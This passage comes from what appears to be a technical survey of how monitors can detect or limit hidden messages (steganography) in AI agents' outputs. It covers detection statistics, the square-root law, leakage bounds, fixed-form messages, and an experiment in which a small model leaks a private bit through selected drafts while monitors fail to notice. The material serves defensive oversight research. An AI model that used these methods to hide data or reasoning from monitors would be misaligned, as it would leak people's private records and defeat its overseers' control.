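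Richter and colleagues also analyze a monitor that reduces each span to a yes-or-no verdict and then takes a majority vote. Their guarantee for this method requires 2 ln(1/ε)/*d*² spans. Halving the divergence therefore quadruples the number of spans required, whereas it only doubles the number for the summed test. At the divergence in the example, the vote's guarantee requires about 690,000 spans. This is a worst case, and the three-word example itself would need far fewer, but voting is generally less efficient because it gives a near-certain giveaway the same weight as a slight hint. A monitoring system that stores a numerical score for every span can later combine faint evidence that yes-or-no flags would not preserve.

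The relative entropies of the tokens within a span also add up. *Anchored Sliding Window* (2026), a paper on hiding messages in language-model text, applies Pinsker's inequality to their sum. A sentence with twenty choices like the one above would have a relative entropy of about 0.2 nats, which raises the limit on *V* from 0.071 to 0.32. Whether a short span gives useful evidence therefore depends on how many imperfect choices it contains.

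The calculation often overstates the evidence from separate spans, because the spans are not independent. If a model that is sending no hidden information happens to favor "promptly" throughout one conversation, a monitor that treats each use as independent evidence would wrongly flag it after a few hundred words. A monitor that checks the running total after every span also needs a stricter threshold, since each check is another chance of a false alarm.

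### The square-root law

A sender can leave less evidence by hiding less in each span, and the evidence shrinks faster than the payload. Filler shows why with a source of independent binary choices. Suppose each span offers two wordings, and an honest system picks the first with probability *p*. The sender replaces a fraction *r* of the choices with payload bits, which are 0 or 1 equally often, so *r* is also the average payload per span. For small *r*, the relative entropy per span is approximately

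*D* ≈ *r*² (*p* − ½)² / [2*p*(1 − *p*)]

There is no term proportional to *r* because probabilities must add up to 1. Raising the probability of one wording lowers the probability of the other by the same amount, and to a first approximation the two effects cancel. The same happens with small departures from other distributions, so hiding at rate *r* generally produces about *cr*² of evidence per span, where *c* depends on the source and the hiding method. Ker (2010), in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, relates *c* to Fisher information, which measures how sensitive a distribution is to a small change in one of its parameters.

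If the sender wants to keep the total relative entropy over *n* spans below a limit δ, then

*ncr*² ≤ δ, so *r* ≤ √(δ/*cn*), and the total payload *nr* ≤ √(*n*δ/*c*)

This is the square-root law. Four times the output hides only twice the payload, and the rate per span falls by half.

For example, if an honest system chooses between the two wordings 60 to 40, *c* is about 0.021. A limit of 0.02 nats keeps *V* at or below 0.1, so even a monitor that reads everything has a detection rate at most 10 percentage points above its false alarm rate. Within that limit, 100 spans can carry about 10 bits, 400 spans can carry about 20, and a 128-bit key takes about 17,000 spans.

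The other half of the law favors the monitor. Filler proves that if the rate shrinks more slowly than 1/√*n*, a monitor that counts how often each option appears can eventually make both of its error rates arbitrarily small. *Fundamental Limits of Covert Bit Insertion in Packets* (Soltani, Goeckel and colleagues, 2018) proves a similar result for data added to network traffic. A sender can safely add on the order of √*n* bits to *n* packets, but a monitor that calculates the average packet size will detect a sender who adds more than that. Neither test requires the monitor to decode anything.

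Vlasov, who studied the square root law in photographs, notes that the version for batches of files assumes that the files are uniform and that both sides know how many there are. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* adapts the result to a single file, and *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (2009) extends it to sources in which each element depends on the one before. If the sender also uses the choice of which elements to change as part of the message, the safe payload grows as √*n* log *n*, which is slightly faster than √*n* but still much slower than *n*. Ker reports that the key must grow at least in proportion to the payload, because otherwise an accurate detector exists even for payloads that the law would allow.

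Experiments with images support the law only in part. Filler presents tests on JPEG files in which the payload that produced a fixed detection error grew as the 0.53 to 0.54 power of the image size, close to a square root. Planolles, Chaumont and Comby (2023), in *A Study on the Invariance in Security Whatever the Dimension of Images*, used a version of the law to set payloads that should have been equally detectable in small images and in images with four times as many pixels. A neural network classified 69 percent of the small images correctly and 62 percent of the larger ones. When they instead adjusted the payloads until a second network's accuracy was about the same at every size, images with sixteen times as many pixels held almost twelve times the payload. The law, including its logarithmic factor, would have allowed only five times the payload.

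*Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography* (Dworetzky and Fridrich, 2025) describes a similar departure. In earlier experiments with collections of up to 16,000 images, the safe payload grew as roughly the 0.85 power of the number of images, so four times as many images carried about 3.2 times the payload. The proposed explanation was that hiding data in some images barely changes the detector's score. In the paper's own experiments, both the exponent and the overall payload generally fell when the sender planned around a different detector from the one the monitor used, which is a reason for a monitor to keep its detector private. All these experiments measure particular trained detectors, and the best possible test might do better, so they don't refute the theorem. But a monitor with an ordinary detector may get less protection than the theorem implies.

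### The dispute over the law

Researchers disagree about how widely the law applies. El-Arsh and colleagues say it holds for any hiding method. Che, Bakshi and Jaggi (2013), in *Reliable Deniable Communication*, recommend taking it "with a pinch of salt", because in other proofs the payload can grow in direct proportion to the output. They say the results conflict because researchers disagree about what kinds of sender are realistic.

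Much of the disagreement disappears once we specify what each side knows, as Ker does in *The Square Root Law in Stegosystems with Imperfect Information* (2010). If the sender knows the cover distribution exactly, the hiding can be perfectly undetectable. The constant *c* is then zero, and only the entropy ceiling limits the payload. If the sender's knowledge is imperfect and the monitor's is perfect, the square-root law applies. Ker also derives a parallel law for a monitor with imperfect knowledge.

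The two cases differ greatly for large payloads. This table continues the example of a 60-to-40 choice, which has an entropy of 0.97 bits, and keeps the 0.02-nat limit for the imperfect sender.

| Payload | Spans needed if the sender matches the cover distribution | Spans needed under the square-root law |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | about 11 | about 100 |
| 128-bit key | about 130 | about 17,000 |
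| Weights of a one-terabyte model | about 8 trillion | about 7 × 10²⁵ |

The 2009 paper on Markov covers described a perfect match for photographs as unlikely ever to be achieved, because neither side fully knows how a camera's images are distributed. But in later work described by Bash, Goeckel and colleagues (2015) in *Hiding Information in Noise*, a sender learns the cover distribution from examples. More traffic then gives the monitor more evidence but also gives the sender a better model of honest output, which can be enough to avoid the law's limit.

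The monitor's uncertainty can have the same effect. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (Sobers, Bash and colleagues, 2016) studies radio transmissions against background noise whose strength changes at random. The sender can transmit at a constant rate, even against the best possible detector, because the monitor can't tell a transmission from an ordinary change in the noise. If the background is stable, the monitor can measure it during quiet periods, and the sender loses this advantage. The nearest equivalent in AI traffic would be an operator who keeps changing the models and prompts that honest agents use, leaving the monitor without a stable baseline.

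A language model sampling from itself can fall under either case, depending on what the sender controls. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* uses an inequality that separates two sources of detectable difference:

*V*(channel, payload output) ≤ *V*(channel, model) + *V*(model, payload output)

"Channel" here means the honest text that the monitor expects. If honest agents run the same model with the same prompts and settings, the first term on the right is zero. If a program controls the random draws and its hiding method preserves the model's probabilities, the second term is also zero. When both terms are zero, the sender's output matches the cover distribution exactly, so the payload can grow in proportion to the length of the output. Reading more of that output gives the monitor no more evidence. To detect the payload, the monitor would need other information,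 such as the random numbers used to choose each token.

Some older methods encode the payload with Huffman codes, a standard compression technique that rounds the model's probabilities. The rounding makes the second term positive, so the square-root law applies again. The law also applies to a model that hides a message by adjusting its own scores, unless it can reproduce its honest distribution exactly. If people wrote the honest text, the first term may be large, but the monitor may then only be detecting that a machine wrote the output, whether or not it contains a payload.

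### When payloads are rare

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if few spans carry payloads. Suppose 1 span in 10,000 carries one, and a detector flags 90 percent of those spans and 1 percent of the rest. Among a million spans, 100 carry payloads, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 spans without payloads. Only 90 of its 10,089 alarms, or about 0.9 percent, are correct.

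Such a detector can still help choose which spans to examine further, since a flagged span is about 90 times as likely to carry a payload as a randomly chosen one. But an alarm alone isn't proof of a payload. For half of the alarms to be correct at the same detection rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 11,000.

Sobers and colleagues give the threshold that minimizes the total number of errors. The monitor should raise an alarm only when the ratio *Q*(*x*)/*P*(*x*) exceeds the prior odds against hiding, which are 9,999 to 1 here, so the evidence must exceed ln 9,999, or 9.2 nats. In the three-word example, one word supplies at most 0.22 nats, so no single word could justify an alarm. At an average of 0.01 nats per word, reaching the threshold would take about 920 words. A monitor that adds up evidence over that many words is judging whole conversations, so the relevant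 base rate is the share of conversations that carry payloads.

The effect of a low base rate also depends on the kind of evidence. Pensia and colleagues illustrate this with a sign that appears under only one of the two hypotheses. Suppose that 1 conversation in 10,000 carries a payload, and that in those conversations 1 span in 100 contains something an honest system never writes. One appearance proves that there is a payload, and the monitor needs about 230 spans to have a 90 percent chance of seeing it. Suppose instead that honest systems show some habit in 1 span in 100 and the sender never does. The monitor then has to infer hiding from the habit's absence. To keep total errors below a tenth of those it would make by never raising an alarm, it needs about 1,150 spans, enough that an honest conversation is very unlikely to lack the habit by chance. A private account number in a web address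 is close to the first kind of evidence if honest agents never put one there. A slight shift in word frequencies is not conclusive, so the monitor has to collect enough of it to overcome the low base rate.

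## Proofs and a test: what reading messages can certify about private information

When an agent handles private records, the payload may be a fact from the record it has just read. Pandey and colleagues ask how much a monitor can certify about such leaks by reading the agent's messages. They give the monitor almost every advantage by telling it how common each private record is, what an honest sender would write about each one, how the receiver responds to any message, and the exact distribution of the agent's messages. Because the monitor has this exact distribution, a lack of data can't explain anything it fails to establish.

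The monitor doesn't know which record the agent read before writing each message. In practice it rarely could, because telling it would disclose the record to one more party. Network logs also contain no trustworthy link between a message and what the agent read.

### Why the same messages fit many senders

Suppose half the records an assistant reads contain a certain diagnosis. An honest assistant ends each message with "Thanks" or "Many thanks" at random, with equal probability. A compromised one writes "Many thanks" if the record contains the diagnosis and "Thanks" otherwise. The monitor sees an even split in both cases, but the honest assistant leaks nothing and the compromised one leaks one bit per message. By adjusting how often the ending follows the record, a sender can leak any amount from 0 to 1 bit per message without changing what the monitor sees.

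Pandey and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If the monitor knows only the overall distributions of records and messages, the leakage could be any value from zero to a maximum. Zero is always possible because a sender can produce the right mix of messages while ignoring the records. The maximum comes from the coupling of records and messages that conveys the most information, and blends of these two extremes give every value in between. If only a quarter of the records contained the diagnosis, the maximum in the example would fall to 0.31 bits, because "Many thanks" would also have to accompany some of the other records. The maximum is zero only when all the records are the same or all the messages are.

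Watching the receiver doesn't narrow the interval, because the receiver responds only to the message. The monitor therefore learns nothing more from the receiver's actions about how the sender chose that message.

*Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) describes a similar problem in ordinary software, shown by Jacob in 1989 and now known as the refinement paradox. A specification often leaves some of a program's behaviour open. A programmer can fill the gap in a way that obeys the specification completely but reveals a secret the specification gave no information about. The distribution of honest messages is such a specification, since it fixes how often each message appears but not when.

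### Why correct work doesn't rule out a leak

A monitor might try to learn more by checking the agent's work as well as its messages. Pandey and colleagues consider an agent that reads incident records and directs each incident to a repair team. Each record contains one of 16 equally likely routes, which the receiver needs, and a private administrative bit that the receiver doesn't need. The agent's message names the route and includes one extra bit. An honest agent sets the extra bit at random, while a leaking agent copies the private bit into it.

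| | Honest sender | Leaking sender |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents routed correctly | All | All |
| Messages whose extra bit is 1 | Half | Half |
| Information about the whole record | 4 bits | 5 bits |
| Information about the private bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Each combination of route, message and receiver's action has the same frequency under both senders, so even a monitor that learns the true route of each incident can't tell the senders apart. The monitor can be sure that the message conveys the 4 bits needed for routing, but it could leak anywhere from 0 to 1 bit more. The receiver could even treat incidents differently depending on the private bit without changing the overall frequency of each action.

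A monitor that could see the private bit would do much better, telling the two senders apart with 75 percent accuracy from one message. Over ten incidents, the leaking sender's extra bit would match the private bit every time, while an honest sender's would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so. This check requires a trusted party who can see both the record and the message, and it can still fail if the sender and receiver share a key.

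Without a key, a receiver's maximum accuracy depends on how closely the distribution of honest messages matches that of the private fact. Suppose a public rule reads each message as 0 or 1, and reads 60 percent of honest messages for some route as 1. If the private bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, a sender that keeps the message distribution unchanged can make the rule recover the bit correctly at most 90 percent of the time. If a monitor tolerates small departures from the expected distribution, this limit rises by the size of the tolerated departure, measured in total variation distance. A tolerance of 0.1 would therefore allow perfect recovery in this example.

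### When the messages do settle the leakage

A monitor that finds the right messages for each route can calculate the total leakage exactly if every route determines either the rest of the record or the exact wording of the honest message. There is nothing further to leak when the route determines the rest of the record, and the sender can't leak more through the choice of wording when the route determines that wording.

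Leakage can still be harmful when its total is known. If every storage failure comes from the same office, a message reporting one also reveals the office. The monitor can at least work out in advance how much such messages disclose.

A single exception to the condition makes the answer uncertain again, though perhaps only slightly. If one of the 16 routes leaves both a fair private bit and an even choice between two wordings, the uncertainty averages one-sixteenth of a bit per message. Free text written by a language model will seldom meet the condition, because even a one-sentence summary can be worded in many ways.

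### A sender that chooses among its own replies

These proofs allow the sender any behaviour, including some that no real agent could manage. Pandey and colleagues therefore also analyse a sender that drafts up to *k* ordinary replies and chooses among them according to the private bit. To do this, the sender must control the software that runs the model. As before, a public rule assigns each message a 0 or 1. If none of the *k* drafts matches the private bit, the sender sends one more ordinary reply. The honest model writes every message sent, but the selection can change how often each message appears.

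Their theorem gives the size of that change in a balanced case, where the private bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 on every route and an honest reply to any record is equally likely to read as either. With *V* as the total variation distance,

*V*(selected messages, honest messages) = (1 − 2⁻ᵏ) × *V*(honest pairs, independent pairs)

Each honest pair is an honest message and the private bit behind it. The independent pairs have the same messages and bits, but each message is unrelated to the bit it is paired with. The distance on the right therefore measures how much honest messages already depend on the private bit.

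The factor in front is 1 − 2⁻ᵏ because, with probability 2⁻ᵏ, none of the *k* drafts fits and the sender sends an ordinary reply that reveals nothing. The factor is 0.75 with two drafts and almost exactly 1 with 16. If the honest dependence is 0.1, no number of drafts can raise the distance above 0.1.

The honest dependence matters because it determines whether the sender's choices change how often a message appears. The model writes some messages only about records whose private bit is 1. If such a message reads as 0 under the public rule, the sender almost always rejects it, and it nearly disappears from the traffic. If it reads as 1, the sender accepts it whenever it comes up, and it becomes almost twice as common. A message that is equally likely for both kinds of record keeps its usual frequency, because favouring it for one kind offsets avoiding it for the other.

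A more discreet honest sender therefore makes selection harder to detect. If honest messages contain no trace of the private bit, selection leaves their distribution unchanged, and no test of messages and task results can find it. The fainter the trace, the more messages a monitor needs. Let *c* be the average squared relative change in the frequency of a message. Over *T* independent messages, the best test's detection rate exceeds its false alarm rate by an amount between

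1 − e^(−*Tc*/12) and ½√(e^(*Tc*) − 1)

If *c* is 0.01, a monitor needs at least 70 messages to reach a gap of 50 percentage points, and about 830 are always enough. Halving the honest dependence at every message cuts *c* to a quarter, so the monitor needs about four times as many messages.

Current agents leak private information even when nobody is attacking them. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea, in which three agents carried out 12 routine tasks such as processing refunds and welcoming new employees. The share of runs that met every data-handling criterion ranged from 37 to 100 percent, depending on the agent, the set of tasks and the institute running them. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) found leaks in 68.8 percent of messages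 between agents and 27.2 percent of final outputs.

These figures count disclosures of private data, so they don't measure how much a message depends on any particular bit, which the theorem requires. They do suggest that selection would often leave some trace today. Developers have good reason to make agents more discreet, since an indiscreet agent leaks private facts to everyone who reads its messages. But each improvement will remove some of the evidence a monitor could use to detect a selecting sender.

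### The test with a small language model

Pandey and colleagues tested the theorem with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model whose weights are public. They wrote 64 synthetic incident records, four for each of 16 routes. The four records for a route had different administrative details, which included the office and the shift that took the report. The private bit had one value for two of these versions and the other value for the remaining two. The prompt asked for the type of fault, its severity and a one-sentence summary, and told the model not to mention or hint at the administrative details.

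The researchers varied the number of drafts and measured how often the receiver's rule recovered the private bit over 8,192 test rounds.

| Drafts (*k*) | Predicted recovery | Measured recovery | Factor 1 − 2⁻ᵏ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.96% | 74.41% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 87.13% | 87.02% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 96.44% | 96.51% | 0.94 |
| 8 | 99.68% | 99.87% | 0.996 |
| 16 | 100.00% | 100.00% | 0.99998 |

With 16 drafts, the receiver recovered the bit in all 8,192 rounds. On ordinary honest messages, the same rule was right 49.9 percent of the time, no better than guessing.

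The agent's routing accuracy gave almost no sign of the leak. It routed 98.60 percent of incidents correctly with selection and 98.90 percent without. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from a loss of 0.65 percentage points to a gain of 0.04. A second batch of honest messages scored 98.69 percent.

Monitors that didn't know about selection did no better. The table gives the AUC for telling selected messages from honest ones.

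| What the monitor used | Messages judged together | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Layout and length | 1 | 0.504 |
| Patterns of characters | 1 | 0.490 |
| How improbable the text was under the honest model | 1 | 0.496 |
| Knowledge of the selection rule | 1 | 0.645 |
| Knowledge of the selection rule | 16 | 0.972 |
| The true private bits and the receiver's rule | 16 | 1.000 |

Applied to the honest messages alone, the theorem implies a distance of 0.189 between honest and selected messages, so no monitor that reads one message at a time could exceed an AUC of 0.671. The informed monitor came close to that limit because the model stated administrative details despite the instruction. At least one such detail appeared in 18.8 percent of honest messages, and honest text carried about 0.26 bits of information about the private bit. When a different prompt asked for the details, honest text carried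 0.74 bits.

An AUC of 0.972 is less impressive once the monitor has to set a threshold. On single messages, the informed monitor caught 8.3 percent of selected messages at a false alarm rate of 4 percent. On groups of 16, it caught 56 percent at a false alarm rate of 1.6 percent. That rate is a single false alarm among only 64 honest groups, so it could easily be several times higher in wider use. If only a small fraction of senders were leaking, most alarms would still be false.

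Unlike a real monitor, the informed monitor also knew the selection rule, had the exact honest model, and could calculate how likely each message was for all 64 possible records. A monitor at a hospital or bank couldn't list every record an agent might read. In a later part of the experiment, a sender that kept the message distribution nearly unchanged conveyed the bit in 97.7 percent of rounds. Against this sender, the informed monitor's AUC over 16 messages fell to 0.540, statistically indistinguishable from chance.

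It is uncertain how far these numbers apply to other agents. A larger model that obeyed the instruction more closely would leave the monitor less evidence, if the theorem's balanced conditions still roughly held. The model's small size is no reason to expect more capable agents to be safer. *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found that pairs of frontier agents could convey a confidential finding with 98.8 percent accuracy, against 25 percent by chance, in messages that a monitor had approved.

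The limit of one bit matters more, because an ordinary reply fits a chosen bit half the time but would fit a chosen 10-bit payload only about once in 1,000 tries. A sender that selects whole messages therefore needs many more tries for larger payloads. The test also treated every message as a separate incident. If the private fact stays the same, as a patient's diagnosis does, a sender that repeats it in every message creates a pattern that a monitor who knows the receiver's rule would notice within a few rounds. However, the sender needs to disclose such a fact only once.

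### Replacing free text with a fixed form

A sender needs some freedom of choice to hide information, so a system can remove that freedom instead of looking for its misuse. Schroeder de Witt traces the idea to Butler Lampson's 1973 note on confinement, the problem of stopping a program from leaking the confidential data it processes. Lampson imagined a service that hides a customer's secrets in the exact amount of its bill. One way to prevent this is to have the customer prepare the bill and let the service's owner only accept or reject it.

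Pandey and colleagues' standard form for routing messages works on the same principle. A trusted program replaces each message with one of 17 standard texts, either the text for the message's route or a rejection if the program can't find a route. The program has no access to the private record, and it doesn't correct the agent's mistakes. In 57,344 comparisons, the receiver made the same decision from the standard text as from the original message. Recovery of the private bit fell from 100 percent to 49.95 percent.

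The proof covers every possible reading rule, whereas that fall alone would show only that the original rule had stopped working. When the agent routes an incident correctly, the standard text depends only on the true route, so only routing errors can carry other information about the record. If the agent misroutes a fraction ε of incidents, and the private bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 on each route, the text reveals at most 2ε bits about it. With 16 drafts the error rate was 1.40 percent, which gives a bound of 0.028 bits per message. A receiver could then guess the private bit correctly at most 51.4 percent of the time, even if it knew the true route and shared a key with the sender.

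Without the assumption that the bit is evenly split, the bound rises to 0.163 bits per message. This bound also applies to larger secrets, so a 128-bit cryptographic key would take at least 785 messages to leak at the same error rate.

Both bounds depend on the actual sender's error rate, not an honest sender's. A sender that misrouted 10 percent of incidents could leak up to 0.2 bits about an evenly split private bit. The operator therefore needs to estimate the sender's error rate by checking a sample of routes against the true records, but no longer has to detect anything in the wording. The bounds cover only the content of the messages, not their timing.

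Schroeder de Witt's warning that a small leak can do great harm applies here only in part. He argues that limiting capacity protects against a strategic sender if the remaining capacity is less than the entropy of the most harmful fact. A limit of 0.028 bits is low enough for an evenly split yes-or-no fact, which has an entropy of 1 bit. But the limit is an average over all incidents, and a sender could concentrate its errors in the few records that matter most, so those records could leak more than the average.

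The method works best when the task has one right answer. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *MNC*, study a looser case, in which an agent knows why someone is unavailable and a coordinator needs only a meeting time. Their system, Minimum-Necessary Communication, chooses the least risky disclosure that suffices for the task from a list defined by the application's developers. It then controls who may forward, log or store the disclosure and when it expires. The system blocked both retrieval after expiry and forwarding, while a filter that released the same short text without these controls allowed them. If eight meeting times would suit everyone, though, an agent free to pick among them could still convey up to 3 bits by its choice. A fixed rule, such as always taking the earliest time, would remove that freedom.

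Both remedies require someone to decide in advance what the receiver may need to know. An agent that has to explain a fault to an engineer or negotiate a contract needs free text, which Pandey and colleagues' bound doesn't cover.

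## Measurements of ordinary output: tokens, reasoning steps and URLs

The entropy of honest output limits how much a perfectly undetectable sender can hide, so a monitor needs to know that entropy. Researchers who study how language models reason have measured it for other purposes, and network engineers have measured something similar in web traffic. A monitor can use these measurements to estimate how much hidden information a reasoning step or a web address could carry.

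### Where a model has a choice

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured the entropy of each token in a model's reasoning. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model from Alibaba, problems from a mathematics competition and sampled its reasoning at temperature 1. Of more than a million tokens, about 51 percent had an entropy below 0.01 and 20 percent had an entropy above 0.672. If the logarithms are natural ones, as is usual in machine learning, these thresholds are about 0.014 and 0.97 bits. The model was therefore almost certain of its next token at about half the positions, while at one in five its choice was roughly as uncertain as a coin toss, or more so.

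The high-entropy tokens were mostly words that connect steps of reasoning, such as "however", "because" and "suppose". Wang and colleagues call them forks, because the choice often decides what the model tries next. The lowest-entropy tokens finished a word, a line of code or a mathematical expression. A payload in a reasoning trace would therefore have to go mainly into the connecting words.

An operator might try to remove this room for hidden information by lowering the temperature. Wang and colleagues varied the temperature separately for the forks and for all other tokens. Lowering it at the forks hurt the model's scores far more than lowering it elsewhere, and raising it moderately at the forks improved them. The operator can make the other tokens almost deterministic with much less harm to the scores, but this removes little of the room because those tokens have little entropy to begin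 with.

Alignment training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions, also reduces the choice. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, describe the effect with a branching factor, the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same average freedom. If *h* is the average entropy per token in bits, the branching factor is

*B* = 2ʰ

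A branching factor of 8 corresponds to 3 bits per token. Yang and colleagues drew 50 responses to each prompt from Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, with and without alignment training, on tasks ranging from exam questions to story writing. Alignment typically divided the branching factor by 2 to 5, which removes 1 to 2.3 bits per token, or 20 to 46 bits from a 20-token sentence. At the start of a response, the factor could fall from 12 to 1.2, or from about 3.6 bits per token to 0.26.

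The branching factor also tended to fall as a response grew longer. In a controlled test, most of this decline came from the model's reliance on its own earlier text, while alignment affected how low the factor started and how steeply it fell. Inserting unexpected text temporarily raised the factor. Search results and tool outputs may also raise an agent's branching factor, so a monitor shouldn't assume that the late steps of a long trace have the least room for hidden information.

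These models are smaller and older than the ones that now run most agents, and the exact figures depend on the settings. Yang and colleagues, for example, sampled only from the most likely tokens that together make up 90 percent of the probability, which lowers the entropy. A monitor needs to repeat the measurement on its own system, with the sampling settings used there and enough samples. Yang and colleagues warn that a simple estimate from a few responses comes out too low because it misses rare continuations, which would lead a monitor to underestimate how much hidden information the output can carry.

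### What a 40-token reasoning step can hold

Suppose a reasoning step has 40 tokens, of which 8 are forks with 1.5 bits of entropy each and 32 are nearly fixed, with 0.02 bits each. The entropy of the step is

8 × 1.5 + 32 × 0.02 = 12.64 bits

This is as much freedom as choosing among about 6,400 equally likely wordings, and 95 percent of it comes from the eight forks. At this upper limit, 11 steps could carry a 128-bit cryptographic key, and a 100-step trace could carry almost ten. Encoding experiments test how much of this capacity a model can use.

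The proportions in the example follow those Wang and colleagues measured, but the values are illustrative. Their data imply that 8 forks in a typical 40 tokens have at least 7.8 bits in total. The figure of 0.02 bits for the rest is probably low, because about 30 percent of the tokens they measured had between 0.014 and 0.97 bits. If all of those tokens were near the top of that range, they would add about 11 bits to the step.

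Adding up the entropies along one trace gives only an estimate of the entropy of the whole step, because a different word at the first fork would have led to different choices later. Averaging these sums over many traces gives the step's entropy.

A monitor also has to account for which text the receiver sees. Suppose half of an agent's possible reasoning traces lead it to recommend supplier A and the other half supplier B. Once the trace is written, the recommendation is certain, so it has no entropy. But a sender who steered the reasoning could have chosen either supplier, so a receiver who sees only the recommendation can still learn one bit. For that receiver, the monitor should measure how much the recommendation varies across all the traces the agent might have written.

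### Why nobody has a trusted baseline for reasoning

All these measurements hold the prompt fixed and record how much the output varies. This is the right approach when a program controls the random draws of an honest model, but it can miss the payload completely when the model itself is the sender. For example, the compromised assistant ended its messages with "Many thanks" only when a record contained a diagnosis. The ending is certain for any given record, so its measured entropy is zero, even though it leaks one bit.

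To detect this, the monitor would need a baseline for how an honest model would choose between the two endings. The suspect model's own probabilities can't serve as that baseline, because they already include the habit the monitor is meant to detect. Collecting traces known to be honest is circular, as Anwar and colleagues pointed out.

An earlier version of the same model is a good guide to where the later version has a choice of tokens, but a poorer guide to how it chooses. Wang and colleagues compared a larger Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers. They marked the 20 percent of positions with the highest entropy under each version and found that about 87 percent of these positions were the same. Two unrelated sets would share only about 20 percent. The training changed the entropy mostly at the high-entropy tokens, where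 a payload would be, and very little elsewhere. A monitor that treated every such change as a sign of hiding would therefore mistake the effects of ordinary training for hidden information.

Ordinary English is an even worse baseline. Traces from OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model released in 2025, contain words such as "disclaim", "overshadow" and "vantage" in places where an English writer wouldn't put them. Suppose one of these words is 1,000 times as common in o3's traces as in ordinary prose, whether or not the traces carry a payload. The word is then no evidence of a payload, but a monitor that used ordinary prose as its baseline would count each appearance as 6.9 nats of evidence. Two appearances would pass the threshold of 9.2 nats that applies when 1 trace in 10,000 carries a payload, so the monitor would raise a false alarm at every payload-free trace that contained the word twice.

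The odd wording may well be harmless. Training that grades only the final answer puts little pressure on the words before it, so a verbal habit could spread without serving any purpose. The words could also be a shorthand that helps the model reason. A monitor that only counts words cannot distinguish either possibility from a private code. Anwar and colleagues designed their measure, the steganographic gap, to work without a cover distribution.

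### What a URL's format allows and what its use allows

The parts of a web address follow stricter rules than prose, so their capacity is easier to calculate. A string of *n* characters from an alphabet of *A* symbols can hold *n* log₂ *A* bits. Many sites label their pages with strings of letters, digits and two punctuation marks, an alphabet of 64 symbols. Twenty-two such characters can hold 22 × 6 = 132 bits, enough for a 128-bit cryptographic key. A version-4 UUID, a common type of random identifier, has 128 bits. The standard fixes 6 of them, and the other 122 are random.

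These figures describe how much the format can carry. The amount a sender can hide undetected may be far less, because it depends on what an honest agent would have put in the same place.

| Part of the address | Bits the format allows | Bits the cover distribution allows |
|---|---|---|
| 22 characters that honest software generates at random | 132 | 132 |
| A version-4 UUID that honest software generates at random | 122 | 122 |
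| A version-4 UUID that the task requires the agent to copy | 122 | 0 |
| One of 1,000 known pages, all equally likely | about 10 | about 10 |
| One of 1,000 known pages, one of them chosen 90 percent of the time | about 10 | about 1.5 |

The maximum of about 10 bits is log₂ 1,000, or 9.97. *Measuring Information Leakage in Website Fingerprinting Attacks and Defenses* (2017), a study of what an eavesdropper can learn about someone's browsing, uses the same maximum for a choice among 1,000 websites. If the agent can only pick from the list, a page with a 200-character address conveys no more than one with a short address. In the last row, the other 999 pages share the remaining 10 percent equally. A sender who picked all 1,000 pages equally often would convey the full 10 bits, but it would soon be noticeable that the usual favorite was no longer picked most often.

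The first two rows are the worst case for a monitor that relies on statistics. An honest random identifier takes every possible value equally often, and under the usual cryptographic assumptions no feasible test can distinguish it from a payload encrypted with a key that the monitor lacks. Collecting more identifiers therefore doesn't help the monitor, whereas imperfectly chosen words give it more evidence over time. A single identifier can also hold ten times as many bits as a single reasoning step, which might hold a dozen.

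The monitor can learn more by checking where the string came from. If the string appeared in a page that the agent received before opening any private file, it can't contain anything from that file. If a trusted service generated the string, the agent didn't choose its contents. A string that first appears in the agent's own output is suspicious. The monitor can sort most addresses this way with a log of everything the agent has read and sent, regardless of how random the strings look. An agent with many identifiers to copy can still convey something by choosing among them, but a choice among 1,000 conveys only about 10 bits, compared with up to 122 for an identifier the agent makes up.

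### Network studies that limit leakage without recognizing it

Security researchers met the same difficulty long before language models. Companies buy data-loss prevention software that searches outgoing traffic for card numbers or passages from confidential documents, but encryption defeats it. In *Towards Quantification of Network-Based Information Leaks via HTTP*, a 2008 workshop paper, Borders and Prakash called finding sensitive data in the general case an impossible task and proposed measuring the maximum amount the traffic could contain.

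Their method predicts each web request from information that didn't originate on the user's computer, such as pages the server sent earlier and the rules of the web protocol. It then counts only the difference between the prediction and the actual request, and it counts anything it cannot predict in full. When someone follows one of *n* links on a page, the method counts log₂ *n* bits, so a link chosen from 64 counts as 6 bits. Images that a browser loads automatically add no bits as long as they load in the expected order. If ten of them load in a different order, the method adds log₂(10!), or about 22 bits, for the order, plus one bit per image because the sender might have left some out.

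The two researchers tried this on six half-hour browsing sessions at different kinds of websites. The bound was between 0.3 and 6 percent of the raw data. They then published a longer paper, *Quantifying Information Leaks in Outbound Web Traffic* (2009). A patent application from the same year, Borders (2009), *Method, system and computer program product for comparing or measuring information content*, describes a version that also runs the scripts on each page and counts the timing of requests. Ten volunteers supplied a month of real browsing, totaling 507,505 requests. The method could not account for 15.8 of the 980 bytes in the average request. A standard compression program, given the same earlier traffic, left 132 bytes.

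An average of 15.8 bytes per request is 126 bits, almost enough for a 128-bit cryptographic key. The average is misleading because a request that matched a known link usually added only a few bytes to the total, while many of the others added a few hundred. Over the month, the bound works out at about 27 kilobytes per person per day. That is too much to protect a key, but at that rate one person's browsing would take about 100,000 years to carry a terabyte of model weights.

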